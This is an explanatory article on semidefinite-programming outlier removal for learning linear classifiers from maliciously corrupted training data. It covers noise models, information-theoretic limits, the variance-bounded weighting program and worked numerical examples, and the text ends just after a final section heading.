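# Semidefinite-programming outlier removal for learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data

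## What is the learning problem, and how much corruption can any learner survive?

Semidefinite-programming outlier removal is a way to train a linear classifier when an adversary has replaced part of the training data. It solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to give each training example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted data has no direction of abnormally large variance. An ordinary training procedure then runs on the weighted data. The method comes from computational learning theory, where a defence is accepted only if it is proven to work against the worst adversary the model allows.

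Leslie Valiant proposed the noise model in 1985, a year after introducing the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. Kearns and Li worked out its basic limits in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They had in mind ordinary sources of error, such as an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment, but saw no good reason to assume that such errors have a convenient form, so they allowed for the worst case. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that the same model is now closely related to data poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training examples.

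### The learning problem

A halfspace is a classifier that labels a point x by the sign of w·x, for a fixed vector w. With w = (2, −1), the point (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 and gets the label +1, while (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 = −1 and gets the label −1. The boundary is the line (in higher dimensions, the hyperplane) where w·x = 0. The labels depend only on the direction of w. The boundary passes through the origin, but appending a constant coordinate 1 to every point lets w encode an offset.

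In Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, points come from an unknown distribution D in d dimensions, and an unknown target halfspace w* labels them. The learner receives labelled examples and, except with a small failure probability δ, must output a classifier whose error on fresh points from D is at most the target error ε. For example, if ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the classifier must mislabel no more than 5% of new points with probability at least 0.99. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Without noise, the problem is easy because linear programming finds a halfspace that fits all the examples.

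With noise, most positive results need assumptions about the data, and these come in two kinds. One is a margin γ, the smallest distance from any clean point to the true separating hyperplane. If w* = (1, 0) and the clean points are (0.3, 5) and (−0.2, −1), the margin is 0.2; the second coordinates don't affect it.

The other is an assumption about the shape of D. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) uses the common one, that D is isotropic log-concave, meaning that it has zero mean and unit covariance and that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. The standard Gaussian qualifies, since its log-density in one dimension is a downward-opening parabola, −x²/2 plus a constant. A density with two well-separated humps does not, because its logarithm dips in the middle. Under this assumption, the mean square of the clean data is exactly 1 along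 every unit direction, and the tails fall at least exponentially, so very distant clean points are rare. An isotropic log-concave distribution also puts some of its mass right next to every hyperplane through the origin, so it cannot have a margin. Results that assume both a margin and a shape have to use a mixture of log-concave pieces that sit away from the boundary.

Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on noisy data is NP-hard, so learners minimise a convex substitute, usually the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), where y is the label. An example with y w·x = 2 has zero loss. One with y w·x = 0.5 is on the correct side but close to the boundary, and has a loss of 0.5. One with y w·x = −3 has a loss of 4. The loss grows linearly as a point moves further to the wrong side, which makes it vulnerable to corrupted data.

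### The adversary

Malicious noise works one example at a time. In the version that Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, sets out, the steps are these:

1. Before any data arrives, the adversary fixes the distribution D, the target w* and the noise rate η, which is below 1/2.
2. The learner asks for an example, and a biased coin decides where it comes from.
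3. With probability 1 − η the example is clean: a point x drawn from D, with its correct label sign(w*·x).
4. With probability η the example is dirty: the adversary hands over any point and any label whatsoever.

The learner never sees the coin, but the adversary knows the learning algorithm, its current state and its whole history, and has unlimited computing power to search for the most damaging example. Dirty points need not look like anything D could produce. They can be a thousand times further out than any clean point, or exactly on top of one with the opposite label. The goal is still error at most ε on clean data, so fitting the dirty examples does not count toward it.

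Kearns and Li began with an adversary that could not foresee the learner's future coin flips or future clean examples. They then observed that their results still hold without this restriction, against an adversary that alters a fixed fraction of the finished sample.

Label-only noise is much milder than malicious noise. In its simplest form, random classification noise, each label flips independently with a fixed probability, and many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy at any flip rate bounded away from 1/2. Adversarial label noise lets an adversary choose which labels are wrong, but the points still follow D, so the adversary cannot add distant ones. Nasty noise is harsher than malicious noise. A malicious adversary can corrupt only the examples selected by random coin flips, while a nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample first and chooses which examples to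 replace, so it can delete clean examples as well as add dirty ones.

### How two points in a hundred reverse a classifier

A small example shows what control over the points is worth. Put 98 clean examples on a line, 49 at position 1 with label +1 and 49 at position −1 with label −1. On a line, w is a single number, and every positive w classifies all of them correctly. Now let the adversary add two examples at position 100 with label −1. The total hinge loss is

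98 · max(0, 1 − w) + 2 · max(0, 1 + 100w)

for any w between −1 and 1, and three values of w are enough to see what happens.

| w | Loss on clean examples | Loss on dirty examples | Total | Clean examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 202 | 202 | none |
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 | no decision |
| −0.01 | 98.98 | 0 | 98.98 | all 98 |

The hinge loss reaches its minimum at w = −0.01. Training finds this minimum, but the resulting classifier mislabels every clean example.

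This happens because, near w = 0, a small increase in w lowers the clean loss at rate 98 but raises the dirty loss at rate 2 × 100 = 200. Each example pulls on w in proportion to its distance from the origin, so the dirty points' total pull depends on both their number and their distance. If the two dirty points were at position 40, their total pull would be 80, less than the clean examples' 98, and the minimum would return to w = 1. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, bases a proof technique on this comparison. The gradients must roughly cancel at the minimum, so a clean point can be misclassified only if the outliers pull hard enough to balance the clean examples around it.

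In the plane, the same attack can tilt the boundary instead of reversing it. For example, suppose 49 clean examples lie at each of (1, 2) and (1, −2) with label +1, and 49 lie at each of (−1, −2) and (−1, 2) with label −1. The vector (1, 0) has zero loss on these examples. Adding four dirty examples at (−100, 100), all with label +1, moves the minimum to about (0.33, 0.34). This turns the vector by about 46 degrees and puts half of the clean examples on the wrong side of the boundary. The dirty examples have this much effect because they all lie in the same direction. If they were equally distant but scattered in different directions, their effects would partly cancel.

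Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, put the noise tolerance of suitably scaled hinge-loss minimisation at order ε²/√d for isotropic log-concave data. They add that this method alone can do no better, because the adversary can concentrate all its noise opposite the target vector, as in the example on the line.

### The limit for any learner

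Dirty examples that look exactly like clean ones limit how much corruption any learner can tolerate, regardless of what it computes or how much data it collects. A better training procedure can reduce the influence of distant points, but not of these examples.

Suppose two targets, A and B, disagree on a region of probability μ under D and agree everywhere else. If A is the true target, clean examples from the disputed region have A's labels and make up a fraction (1 − η)μ of the learner's data. The adversary adds an equal fraction of examples from the same region with B's labels, and uses any remaining budget on correctly labelled examples from outside the region. If B is the true target, the adversary does the same with A's labels. In both cases, half the examples in the disputed region have A's labels and half have B's, and the rest of the data is identical, so no statistical test can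 distinguish the two cases.

The adversary can afford this when (1 − η)μ ≤ η, which rearranges to

μ ≤ η/(1 − η).

The argument is implicit in the work of Kearns and Li, who called their technique the method of induced distributions. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Xiaoyu Li, 2026) later proved that the condition is exact, meaning that if μ is any larger, no pair of adversary strategies makes the two data streams coincide.

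To turn this into a bound on noise tolerance, let D put the whole disputed mass on a single point. Any fixed classifier has to label that point one way or the other, and so has error μ under one of the two targets. Set μ = ε. The adversary can hide the truth whenever ε(1 − η) ≤ η, that is, whenever

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

At or above that rate, no learner can guarantee error below ε for every distribution. An adversary with a higher noise rate than it needs can send honest examples part of the time.

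At η = 0.1, the critical disagreement is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Of 1,000 examples, about 900 are clean and 100 dirty. One ninth of the clean examples, or 100, fall on the disputed point with the true label, and the adversary places its 100 on the same point with the false label. The learner receives 800 uncontested examples and a 100–100 tie. However it breaks the tie, its error is 11.1% for one of the targets. A learner that must reach 10% error can therefore tolerate a noise rate of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Kearns and Li similarly say that 90 percent accuracy requires less than about 10 percent error in the data.

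Learning also takes more data as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the noise rate is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), a learner needs at least order ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how rich the class of classifiers is (for halfspaces through the origin, it equals the dimension of the space). Halving the distance to the limit can therefore quadruple the data required.

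The single heavy point accounts for a factor of two in the error. Xiaoyu Li builds a version for halfspaces in which the clean data is spread out and has a margin. For η = 0.1, eight ninths of this data can lie in a ball centred in the direction (1, 1), and one ninth in a ball centred in the direction (1, −1). The target (1, 0) labels everything +1, while the target (0, 1) labels the smaller ball −1. The adversary balances the labels inside the smaller ball. But the learner can now hedge by outputting the halfspace with w in the direction (1, 1), whose boundary cuts the smaller ball in half. Its error is then 1/18, about 5.6%, whichever target is true.

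Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that a learner that can hedge by answering at random on doubtful points can reduce its error to essentially half of η/(1 − η) for every distribution, and that no learner can do better. Fixed classifiers can match this when no point carries much probability. The limit on noise tolerance then rises from ε/(1 + ε) to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which for 10% error is 16.7% instead of 9.1%. This seems to conflict with a remark by Awasthi and colleagues that the original limit also holds when D is uniform on a sphere, where no point carries much probability. The safer reading is that the limit on the sphere is still proportional to ε, but with a different constant.

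All of these limits apply to the worst case over some family of distributions. A margin alone does not remove them, as the example of the two balls shows, but adding the right kind of density around the clean points can, and a learner can then tolerate a constant noise rate.

### The first efficient benchmark

Without limits on running time, a brute-force search for the classifier that agrees with the most examples reaches error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise, as Blanc and colleagues recall. This is optimal up to a constant. For halfspaces, however, the search is NP-hard, so the open question was how well an efficient learner could do.

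Kearns and Li gave a first answer that reuses any efficient learner for clean data. Let s be the number of examples the learner needs to reach error ε/8 with probability one half. Their method runs the learner repeatedly on fresh batches of s examples. Most batches contain dirty examples and may yield useless classifiers, but if the noise rate η is at most about (ln s)/s, a batch is entirely clean with probability at least 1/s². After a number of runs of order s², at least one has therefore very probably succeeded. The method then tests every classifier on a further noisy sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. At noise rates well below ε, the dirty test examples are too few to make a bad classifier look better than a good one.

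For halfspaces, s is of order d/ε, and the method tolerates noise of order ε/d, up to a logarithmic factor. If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, then ignoring constants, s = 1,000 and the tolerated rate is (ln 1,000)/1,000, or about 0.7%. At that rate, roughly one batch in a thousand is clean, so the method needs about a thousand tries to find one. At a noise rate of 5%, which is still below the 9.1% limit, the chance of a clean batch is 0.95 to the power 1,000, or about 5 in 10²³.

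The procedure works only when it draws a batch with no dirty examples, and at any fixed noise rate such a batch becomes hopelessly unlikely as the dimension grows. For arbitrary distributions, the factor-of-d gap between ε/d and ε remained for many years. Progress came from assuming more about the clean data, so that dirty examples would have to resemble it or be detectable.

### Variance in every direction

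Corrupted examples can stand out by creating too much variance along some direction, and semidefinite programming can rule this out for all directions at once. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. For data points x₁, …, xₙ with weights q₁, …, qₙ, let M be the average of the matrices qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. Then wᵀMw is the average of qᵢ(w·xᵢ)², the weighted mean square of the data along w, which is its variance when the mean is zero. This is at most a budget σ̄² for every unit vector w exactly when σ̄²I − M is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. A single condition on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the weights therefore replaces infinitely many inequalities, one for each direction. A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and conditions of this kind. It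 is convex, and standard algorithms solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The outlier-removal step that Shen analysed in 2021 imposes such a bound over a whole set of directions together. The example on the line has only one direction to check. The clean examples have mean square 1 along it, and the two dirty ones raise that to about 201.

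## How does the program decide which examples to trust?

The program takes the n training points x₁, …, xₙ and two numbers that the learner fixes beforehand, the removal budget ξ and the variance budget σ̄². It looks for weights q₁, …, qₙ that meet three conditions:

1. Every weight qᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
2. The weights add up to at least (1 − ξ)n.
3. For every unit vector w, the weighted mean square (1/n) Σ qᵢ(w·xᵢ)² is at most σ̄².

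The program accepts any weights that meet all three conditions, with no objective to maximise, and the guarantees hold for whichever set the solver returns. Awasthi and colleagues introduced the scheme for only directions w close to the current classifier, whereas Shen's 2025 paper uses the version above, which covers all directions.

The second and third conditions constrain the weights in opposite directions. Setting every weight to 0 satisfies the third but violates the second, while setting every weight to 1 satisfies the second but violates the third if the adversary has planted distant points. The learner chooses ξ as an upper bound on the dirty fraction of the sample, and σ̄² as an upper bound on the mean square of the clean data in any direction. With these choices and a large enough sample, the ideal weights (1 on every clean example and 0 on every dirty one) meet all three conditions.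 The learner can't compute these weights directly because it doesn't know which examples are dirty, but the solver only has to find weights that meet the same conditions.

In the example on the line, 98 clean examples lay at distance 1 from the origin and two dirty ones at position 100. With ξ = 0.02 and σ̄² = 2, if the clean examples keep weight 1 and each dirty one has weight p, the third condition becomes (98 + 20,000p)/100 ≤ 2, so p can be at most 0.0051. The dirty examples' pull on w falls from 200 to about 1, while the clean examples' pull stays at 98, so minimising the weighted hinge loss gives w = 1 again.

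### One matrix inequality or infinitely many linear ones

The third condition covers infinitely many directions, but it holds exactly when the single matrix σ̄²I − M is positive semidefinite, where M = (1/n) Σ qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. In the usual notation,

(1/n) Σ qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ ⪯ σ̄²I,

where A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. The direction with the largest weighted mean square is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, so a single eigenvalue computation checks all directions for a given set of weights.

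In the plane, M has only three distinct entries: the weighted mean squares a and c of the two coordinates, and the weighted mean b of their product. The matrix inequality then says that a and c are at most σ̄² and that

(σ̄² − a)(σ̄² − c) ≥ b².

Suppose σ̄² = 2, a = c = 1.5 and b = 1. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 1, so the condition fails. The mean square along the diagonal is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which exceeds the budget of 2. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss this because each coordinate's mean square is only 1.5.

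The two forms explain why the literature has two names for the program. For a fixed direction w, the third condition is a linear inequality in the weights, in which qᵢ has the coefficient (w·xᵢ)²/n. Each direction gives one such constraint, so Awasthi and colleagues describe a linear program with infinitely many constraints, and Shen (2025) calls it a linear program in the main text and a "semi-infinite" one in the proofs. An ordinary linear program has finitely many constraints, and its feasible region has flat sides. Here the boundary can be curved, as the product (σ̄² − a)(σ̄² − c) suggests, so in general no finite list of linear inequalities describes the region exactly. The matrix form makes it a semidefinite program. Xiaoyu Li writes out this form and shows that it is the same program, although the name "the variance LP" remains in the accompanying algorithm. Zeng and Shen (2025), in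 *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, use the name "semidefinite program" for a variant that replaces the matrix wwᵀ with a more general matrix variable.

### What the learner would like to bound

Variance matters because it limits how much the dirty examples can influence the classifier during training. The hinge loss on an example (x, y) has gradient −yx when y w·x is below 1 and zero gradient when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the loss has a corner, so any value between those two can serve as the gradient. When each example is weighted by qᵢ, the dirty examples contribute a total of the form Σ aᵢqᵢxᵢ to the gradient, where each aᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the labels and the current w.

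Shen's analysis takes the worst case over these numbers. The linear sum norm of a weighted set of points is the greatest length that Σ aᵢqᵢxᵢ can have when each aᵢ is between −1 and 1. It depends only on the points and their weights, so it limits the dirty examples' influence regardless of their labels or the current state of training.

The points (10, 0) and (−10, 0), both with weight 1, have an ordinary sum of zero. Their linear sum norm is 20, because a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1 make the two vectors point the same way. An adversary can achieve the same effect by giving the points opposite labels. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are just as far from the origin, but their linear sum norm is √200, or about 14.1. The norm is greatest when all the points lie on one line through the origin.

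Xiaoyu Li uses an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

linear sum norm = the largest value, over unit vectors w, of Σ qᵢ|w·xᵢ|.

The two agree because the length of a vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector, and for a given w the best choice of aᵢ is the sign of w·xᵢ.

Ideally, the learner would choose weights that make the linear sum norm of the dirty points small, but it does not know which points are dirty. Shen gets around this in two steps. The first step is to consider the norm of the whole sample, which is at least as large as the norm of any part of it because setting aᵢ = 0 removes a point from the sum. The learner could therefore try to make the norm of the whole sample small, while requiring a large total weight so that the weights are not all zero. But this means searching over the weights while also maximising over all the numbers aᵢ, and Shen knows of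 no way to do that in polynomial time. The second step replaces the norm with the weighted mean square, which is tractable.

The replacement works because a group of points' pull grows in proportion to its distance, while its contribution to the mean square grows with the distance squared. If a fraction η of the sample sits at distance R in one direction, it adds ηRn to the pull in that direction and ηR² to the mean square. A small group can pull hard only if its points are both distant and aligned, and such a group makes the mean square in its direction noticeably larger than in clean data, where the mean square is modest in every direction.

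Awasthi and colleagues use variance to measure how coordinated the noisy examples' effects are, as Klivans, Long and Servedio did in an earlier outlier-removal method. Shen's 2021 analysis traces the idea of using a small second moment to certify that data is clean to a 1996 work by Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala. The idea later became the main technique in robust mean estimation, the task of finding the average of data that an adversary has partly corrupted.

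Awasthi and colleagues also describe an attack that shows why distance from the boundary is a poor test. The adversary puts a mislabelled point very close to the true separating hyperplane but extremely far from the origin. If w tilts even a little away from the true classifier, w·x becomes enormous, and the loss on this one point can outweigh the loss on all the clean examples. The point also greatly increases the mean square along the tilted direction, so a constraint on that direction forces the point's weight down.

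### From a variance budget to a bound on pull

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the third condition into a bound on the dirty points' linear sum norm. It says that the sum of products uᵢvᵢ is at most the square root of Σuᵢ² times the square root of Σvᵢ². Write D for the set of dirty points, which holds at most ξn of the n points, and fix any unit vector w. Splitting each weight into √qᵢ · √qᵢ gives

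Σ_D qᵢ|w·xᵢ| = Σ_D √qᵢ · √qᵢ|w·xᵢ| ≤ √(Σ_D qᵢ) · √(Σ_D qᵢ(w·xᵢ)²).

The first factor is at most √(ξn), because D has at most ξn points and no weight exceeds 1. For the second factor, the learner does not need to know which points are in D. Every term qᵢ(w·xᵢ)² is at least zero, so the sum over D is at most the sum over the whole sample, and the third condition keeps that at or below σ̄²n. The second factor is therefore at most σ̄√n. Multiplying the two and taking the worst w gives

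linear sum norm of the dirty points ≤ σ̄√ξ · n.

This is Shen's bound. (A reader who checks it against the original should know that the printed proof of Shen's supporting lemma drops a factor of √m for a set of m points, which the lemma itself states correctly.)

How much the weights help depends on the dimension. Shen scales the data so that clean points have length of order 1 and σ̄ is of order 1/√d, and deletes any point much longer than a clean one could plausibly be. This example uses d = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and ξ = 0.01, and ignores constants. If 10,000 dirty points of length 1 lie in the same direction, their linear sum norm is 10,000 without weights, while the bound with weights is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

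If the dirty points were fresh draws from the clean distribution, their norm would be of order σ̄ξn, which is only 100 here. Shen notes this gap, a factor of 1/√ξ, and suggests it probably comes from replacing the linear sum norm with the variance. The gap is acceptable for Shen's purposes because ξ is a constant, which makes 1/√ξ a constant too.

### A worked example in the plane

In this example, 90 clean points are spaced evenly around the circle of radius √2 centred on the origin. Their mean is zero and their mean square is 1 in every direction, so their covariance is the identity matrix. Points in the right half have label +1 and points in the left half have label −1, so (1, 0) is a correct classifier. The adversary adds ten points at (10, 0), all with label −1. The parameters are σ̄² = 2 and ξ = 0.1.

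Without weights, the clean points pull w towards the correct side with a total strength of about 81, the sum of their distances from the vertical axis. The planted points pull the other way with strength 10 × 10 = 100, so the hinge loss reaches its minimum at w = (−0.1, 0), which mislabels all 90 clean points.

Now apply the program. At full weight, the mean square is (90 + 10 × 100)/100 = 10.9 along (1, 0) and 90/100 = 0.9 along (0, 1). The first is far over the budget of 2. If the clean points keep weight 1 and each planted point has weight p, the condition along (1, 0) becomes

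(90 + 1,000p)/100 ≤ 2, or p ≤ 0.11.

The planted points' pull falls from 100 to at most 10 × 0.11 × 10 = 11. The clean points' pull of 81 is now larger, so the minimum moves to a positive multiple of (1, 0), which labels every clean point correctly. The total weight is at least the required 90 and at most 91.1. The solver could raise p slightly by taking weight from the clean points furthest out along (1, 0), but the second condition still limits p to about 0.112.

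An adversary that knows the program would plant its points closer than distance 10. Ten points at distance R fit within the budget at full weight if (90 + 10R²)/100 ≤ 2, which means R² ≤ 11, or R of at most about 3.3. At distance 3.3, they can pull with strength 33, three times as much as at distance 10. The table gives the greatest weight and pull for other distances, with the clean points at weight 1.

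| Distance of the ten planted points | Mean square along (1, 0) at full weight | Greatest weight each can keep | Pull at full weight | Pull after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3.3 | 2.0 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.44 | 50 | 22 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000.9 | 0.0011 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Moving the planted points farther out increases their pull up to a distance of about 3.3. At a distance R beyond that, the greatest weight they can receive falls as 11/R², so their remaining pull falls as 110/R. Extreme outliers therefore do almost no damage here, although they do the most damage to ordinary training.

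The general bound for this example is σ̄√ξ · n = √2 × √0.1 × 100, or about 45, but the adversary reaches only about 33. The bound is higher because the proof lets the dirty points use the whole variance budget. The budget allows a sum of squares of 200 along (1, 0), and the clean points use 90 of it, which leaves 110. Ten dirty points that share 110 can pull with strength √(10 × 110), or about 33. If they shared all 200, they could pull with strength √(10 × 200), or about 45. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact here because all the dirty points are in the same place.

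The bound is therefore close to what an adversary can achieve. Ten points spread around the clean circle would have a linear sum norm of about 9, so the planted points at distance 3.3 have more than three times the influence of clean-looking ones while still passing the variance test. At least part of the gap that Shen noted therefore comes from a weakness in the test, and a sharper proof would not remove that part. Limiting the average of a higher power of |w·xᵢ|, such as the fourth, can narrow the gap because distant points then count for more, but it requires more computation.

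### Why weights instead of deletions

Earlier outlier-removal methods decided whether to keep or delete each example. Awasthi and colleagues replaced these decisions with weights, which help partly because they make the problem easier to solve computationally. There are about 17 trillion ways to delete ten points out of 100, and the deletion problem has no obvious structure that would let a learner avoid searching through them. Fractional weights make the set of solutions convex, so if two sets of weights meet all three conditions, their average does too. Efficient solvers rely on this property.

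The second condition keeps the weighted sample close to the original one. Awasthi and colleagues show that if the learner rescales the weights to add up to 1, the resulting distribution is within ξ of the uniform distribution over the sample in total variation. No group's share of the data therefore changes by more than ξ. In the planar example with p = 0.11, the largest change is about 0.088, and the limit is 0.1.

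The condition allows the lost weight to come from clean examples. If all ξn dirty examples keep full weight, the solver may remove up to ξn of weight from the clean ones and still return a valid answer. The clean examples therefore keep a total weight of at least (1 − ξ)n − ξn = (1 − 2ξ)n. With planted points at distance 3.3, they keep at least 80 of their 90 units. A solver that maximised the total weight would give every example a weight of 1 in that case, but the guarantees do not require maximisation.

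Awasthi and colleagues interpret each weight as the algorithm's confidence that the example is not noisy. This interpretation is helpful, but it can mislead if taken as a judgment of individual examples, because the program controls the combined influence of a group of examples, which is all the proof needs. In the planar example, the ten planted points are identical, and the third condition limits only their combined weight, to 1.1 when the clean points keep weight 1. The solver may give each planted point 0.11, or give one of them weight 1, another 0.1 and the rest 0. Both solutions are valid and leave a pull of 11.

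### Labels, and dirty points that look clean

None of the three conditions uses labels, so false labels cannot distort the weights. The linear sum norm already allows for every possible labelling through the numbers aᵢ, so once it is small, the adversary cannot increase the dirty points' influence by changing their labels. Computing the weights without labels also lets the original algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues request fewer labels. It computes the weights on unlabelled points, samples examples according to those weights, and requests labels only for the sample. The version in Shen's 2021 analysis also computes the weights first, but then requests labels for all the weighted points.

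The weighting step does nothing about a false label on an ordinary-looking point. Suppose the adversary in the planar example spreads its ten points around the clean circle and gives each one the wrong label. The mean square is then about 1 in every direction, well under the budget of 2, so weight 1 on every example is a valid answer. Shen argues that any reasonable method should behave this way. An adversary can draw its points from the clean distribution itself, and a rule that gave low weight to such points would have to give low weight to clean ones too. Xiaoyu Li points out that the variance constraints depend only on the collection of points, so when dirty and clean points share the same locations, no procedure that works from these constraints without labels can tell them apart.

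In Zeng and Shen's two-stage algorithm, the weighting step deals with points in abnormal positions, and hinge-loss minimisation then has to cope with the remaining false labels. It can do so in the planar example because the ten mislabelled points on the circle together pull with a strength of at most about 9 in any direction, while the 90 clean points pull towards the correct classifier with a strength of 81.

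## When does a valid set of weights exist?

The program has a solution whenever the ideal weights (1 on clean examples, 0 on dirty ones) meet its three conditions. They do if at most a fraction ξ of the sample is dirty and the clean examples have a mean square of at most σ̄² along every direction.

The proof is short. The ideal weights lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to the number of clean examples, which is at least (1 − ξ)n. For the third condition, write C for the set of clean points and |C| for their number. The dirty points have weight 0, so the weighted mean square along any unit vector w is

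(1/n) Σ_C (w·xᵢ)² = (|C|/n) × (mean square of the clean points along w) ≤ σ̄².

This argument does not depend on where the dirty points are, so an adversary with at most ξn of them cannot make the program unsolvable by moving them. Deleting clean examples would not help the adversary either, because it only lowers the sum.

The two requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The example on the line, with 98 clean points at distance 1 and two dirty ones, shows this when ξ = 0.05 and σ̄² = 0.97. The ideal weights give a mean square of 0.98, which exceeds σ̄². Setting one clean example's weight to 0 as well lowers the mean square to 0.97 and leaves a total weight of 97, above the required 95.

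### Why any solution will do

The solver may return weights that are very different from the ideal ones, such as weight 1 on every example. The guarantee in Shen's 2025 paper still holds because it relies on only two properties of the weights, which every valid set has.

One bound limits the dirty points' pull to σ̄√ξ · n, and the other guarantees a minimum weight for every large group of clean points. If a group contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean points, its weight is at least (ρ − 2ξ)n, because the clean points together keep a weight of at least (1 − 2ξ)n and those outside the group account for at most (1 − ρ)n of it.

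With ξ = 0.01, any group containing a tenth of the clean points keeps a total weight of at least 0.08n. This bound follows from counting alone, so it holds for all such groups at once, including groups that depend on the weights or on the classifier trained with them. Shen's analysis needs this because its groups consist of clean points that lie close to a given test point along the learned vector w, which is not known until training is over.

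### How large a sample keeps the clean variance down

Shen assumes the clean points come from a mixture of log-concave clusters. Each cluster's centre is within distance r of the origin, and its variance is at most 1/d in every direction. A cluster's mean square along any direction is its variance plus its squared mean, so the true mean square of the clean data is at most 1/d + r². Shen sets σ̄² to twice this bound, 2(1/d + r²), which allows for chance variation in the sample.

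A very small clean sample will exceed even the doubled bound. Suppose r = 0 and a typical clean point has length about 1. In the direction of any such point, that point alone contributes about 1/n to the mean square. The doubled bound is 2/d, so the clean data exceeds it when there are fewer than about d/2 points.

A sample of order d is enough for isotropic log-concave data. In *Sharp bounds on the rate of convergence of the empirical covariance matrix*, Adamczak, Litvak and colleagues (2010) proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c√d), the sample mean square is within C√(d/n) of its true value of 1 in every direction at once, where c and C are constants. For Gaussian data in high dimension, the largest sample mean square in any direction is close to (1 + √(d/n))² times the true value. This factor is about 4 at n = d and just under 2 at n = 6d, so about six examples per dimension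 would keep Gaussian data within Shen's budget.

Shen's own proof uses a matrix Chernoff inequality, which limits how large an eigenvalue a sum of independent random matrices can have. Each clean point x supplies the matrix xxᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is the squared length of x. If no clean point has squared length above L, the chance that m clean points exceed the budget is at most

d · (e/4)^(m(1/d + r²)/L).

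Since e/4 is about 0.68, this shrinks quickly once m is much larger than dL. Clean log-concave points have length at most logarithmic in m, so a sample of order d times some logarithms suffices. Shen's sample size is 32d·log⁴(9d/δ), which for d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 is about 1.1 billion examples, or about a million per dimension. The gap between this and six per dimension is due more to the proof than to the data, and Shen made little effort to optimise the constants.

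The same matrix inequality was the main advance in Shen's 2021 analysis of the original algorithm, which uses narrow bands around the boundary. Awasthi and colleagues had used a general theorem whose sample size grows with d times the squared range of (w·x)². For log-concave data that range is of order d, so the theorem required on the order of d³ samples. A more careful argument of the same general kind reduces this to d², and the matrix inequality reduces it to d, up to logarithmic factors.

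### Pruning very distant points

Before computing any weights, Shen's 2025 algorithm deletes every point whose length exceeds r + log(9n/δ). The threshold comes from a tail bound for log-concave distributions, which Awasthi and colleagues also list among their tools. In Shen's scaling, a clean point lies further than α from its cluster's centre with probability at most e^(1 − α). Setting α = log(9n/δ) and summing over n points shows that the algorithm deletes any clean point with probability at most about 0.3δ.

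The threshold is loose enough that an adversary can still plant points about twenty times further out than a typical clean point. With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about r + 21, while a typical clean point is within about 1 of its centre.

Whether a valid set of weights exists does not depend on pruning. The ideal weights already give distant dirty points weight 0, and the variance condition limits their weight in any other valid solution. Shen only has to show that pruning is harmless, and it is, because the dirty fraction cannot rise when pruning deletes only dirty points. In practice, pruning is a precaution that keeps extreme numbers out of the solver.

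### What the learner has to supply

The algorithm computes both budgets from numbers that the learner provides in advance.

| Input | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| η₀ | Upper bound on the noise rate η | ξ = 2η₀ |
| r | Upper bound on the distance of cluster centres from the origin | σ̄² = 2(1/d + r²), and the pruning threshold |
| δ | Allowed probability of failure | Sample size and pruning threshold |
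| ε | Target error | Sample size |
| γ | Margin | Limit on the length of w in training |

The learner must also scale the data so that no cluster has variance above 1/d in any direction.

ξ includes a factor of 2 because η is a probability, and the fraction of dirty examples in a particular sample can exceed it. By a Chernoff bound, the chance of more than 2η₀n dirty examples is at most exp(−η₀n/3). With η₀ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the expected number of dirty examples is at most 100, ξ allows for 200, and the chance of exceeding 200 is below 10⁻¹⁴.

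Shen's main theorem needs η₀, the upper bound on the noise rate, to be at most 2⁻³², about 2.3 in ten billion. Within that range the learner does not have to know the true rate, because η₀ = 2⁻³² covers every smaller rate with the same target error. Shen remarks that a bound on the noise rate is often available in practice, and that a constant such as η₀ = 1/4 would work. The program does have a solution at η₀ = 1/4, but ξ is then 1/2 and the minimum weight (ρ − 2ξ)n is never positive, so the guarantee is empty.

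### Budgets that are too low or too high

The planar example, where the original settings were ξ = 0.1 and σ̄² = 2, shows what each mistake does.

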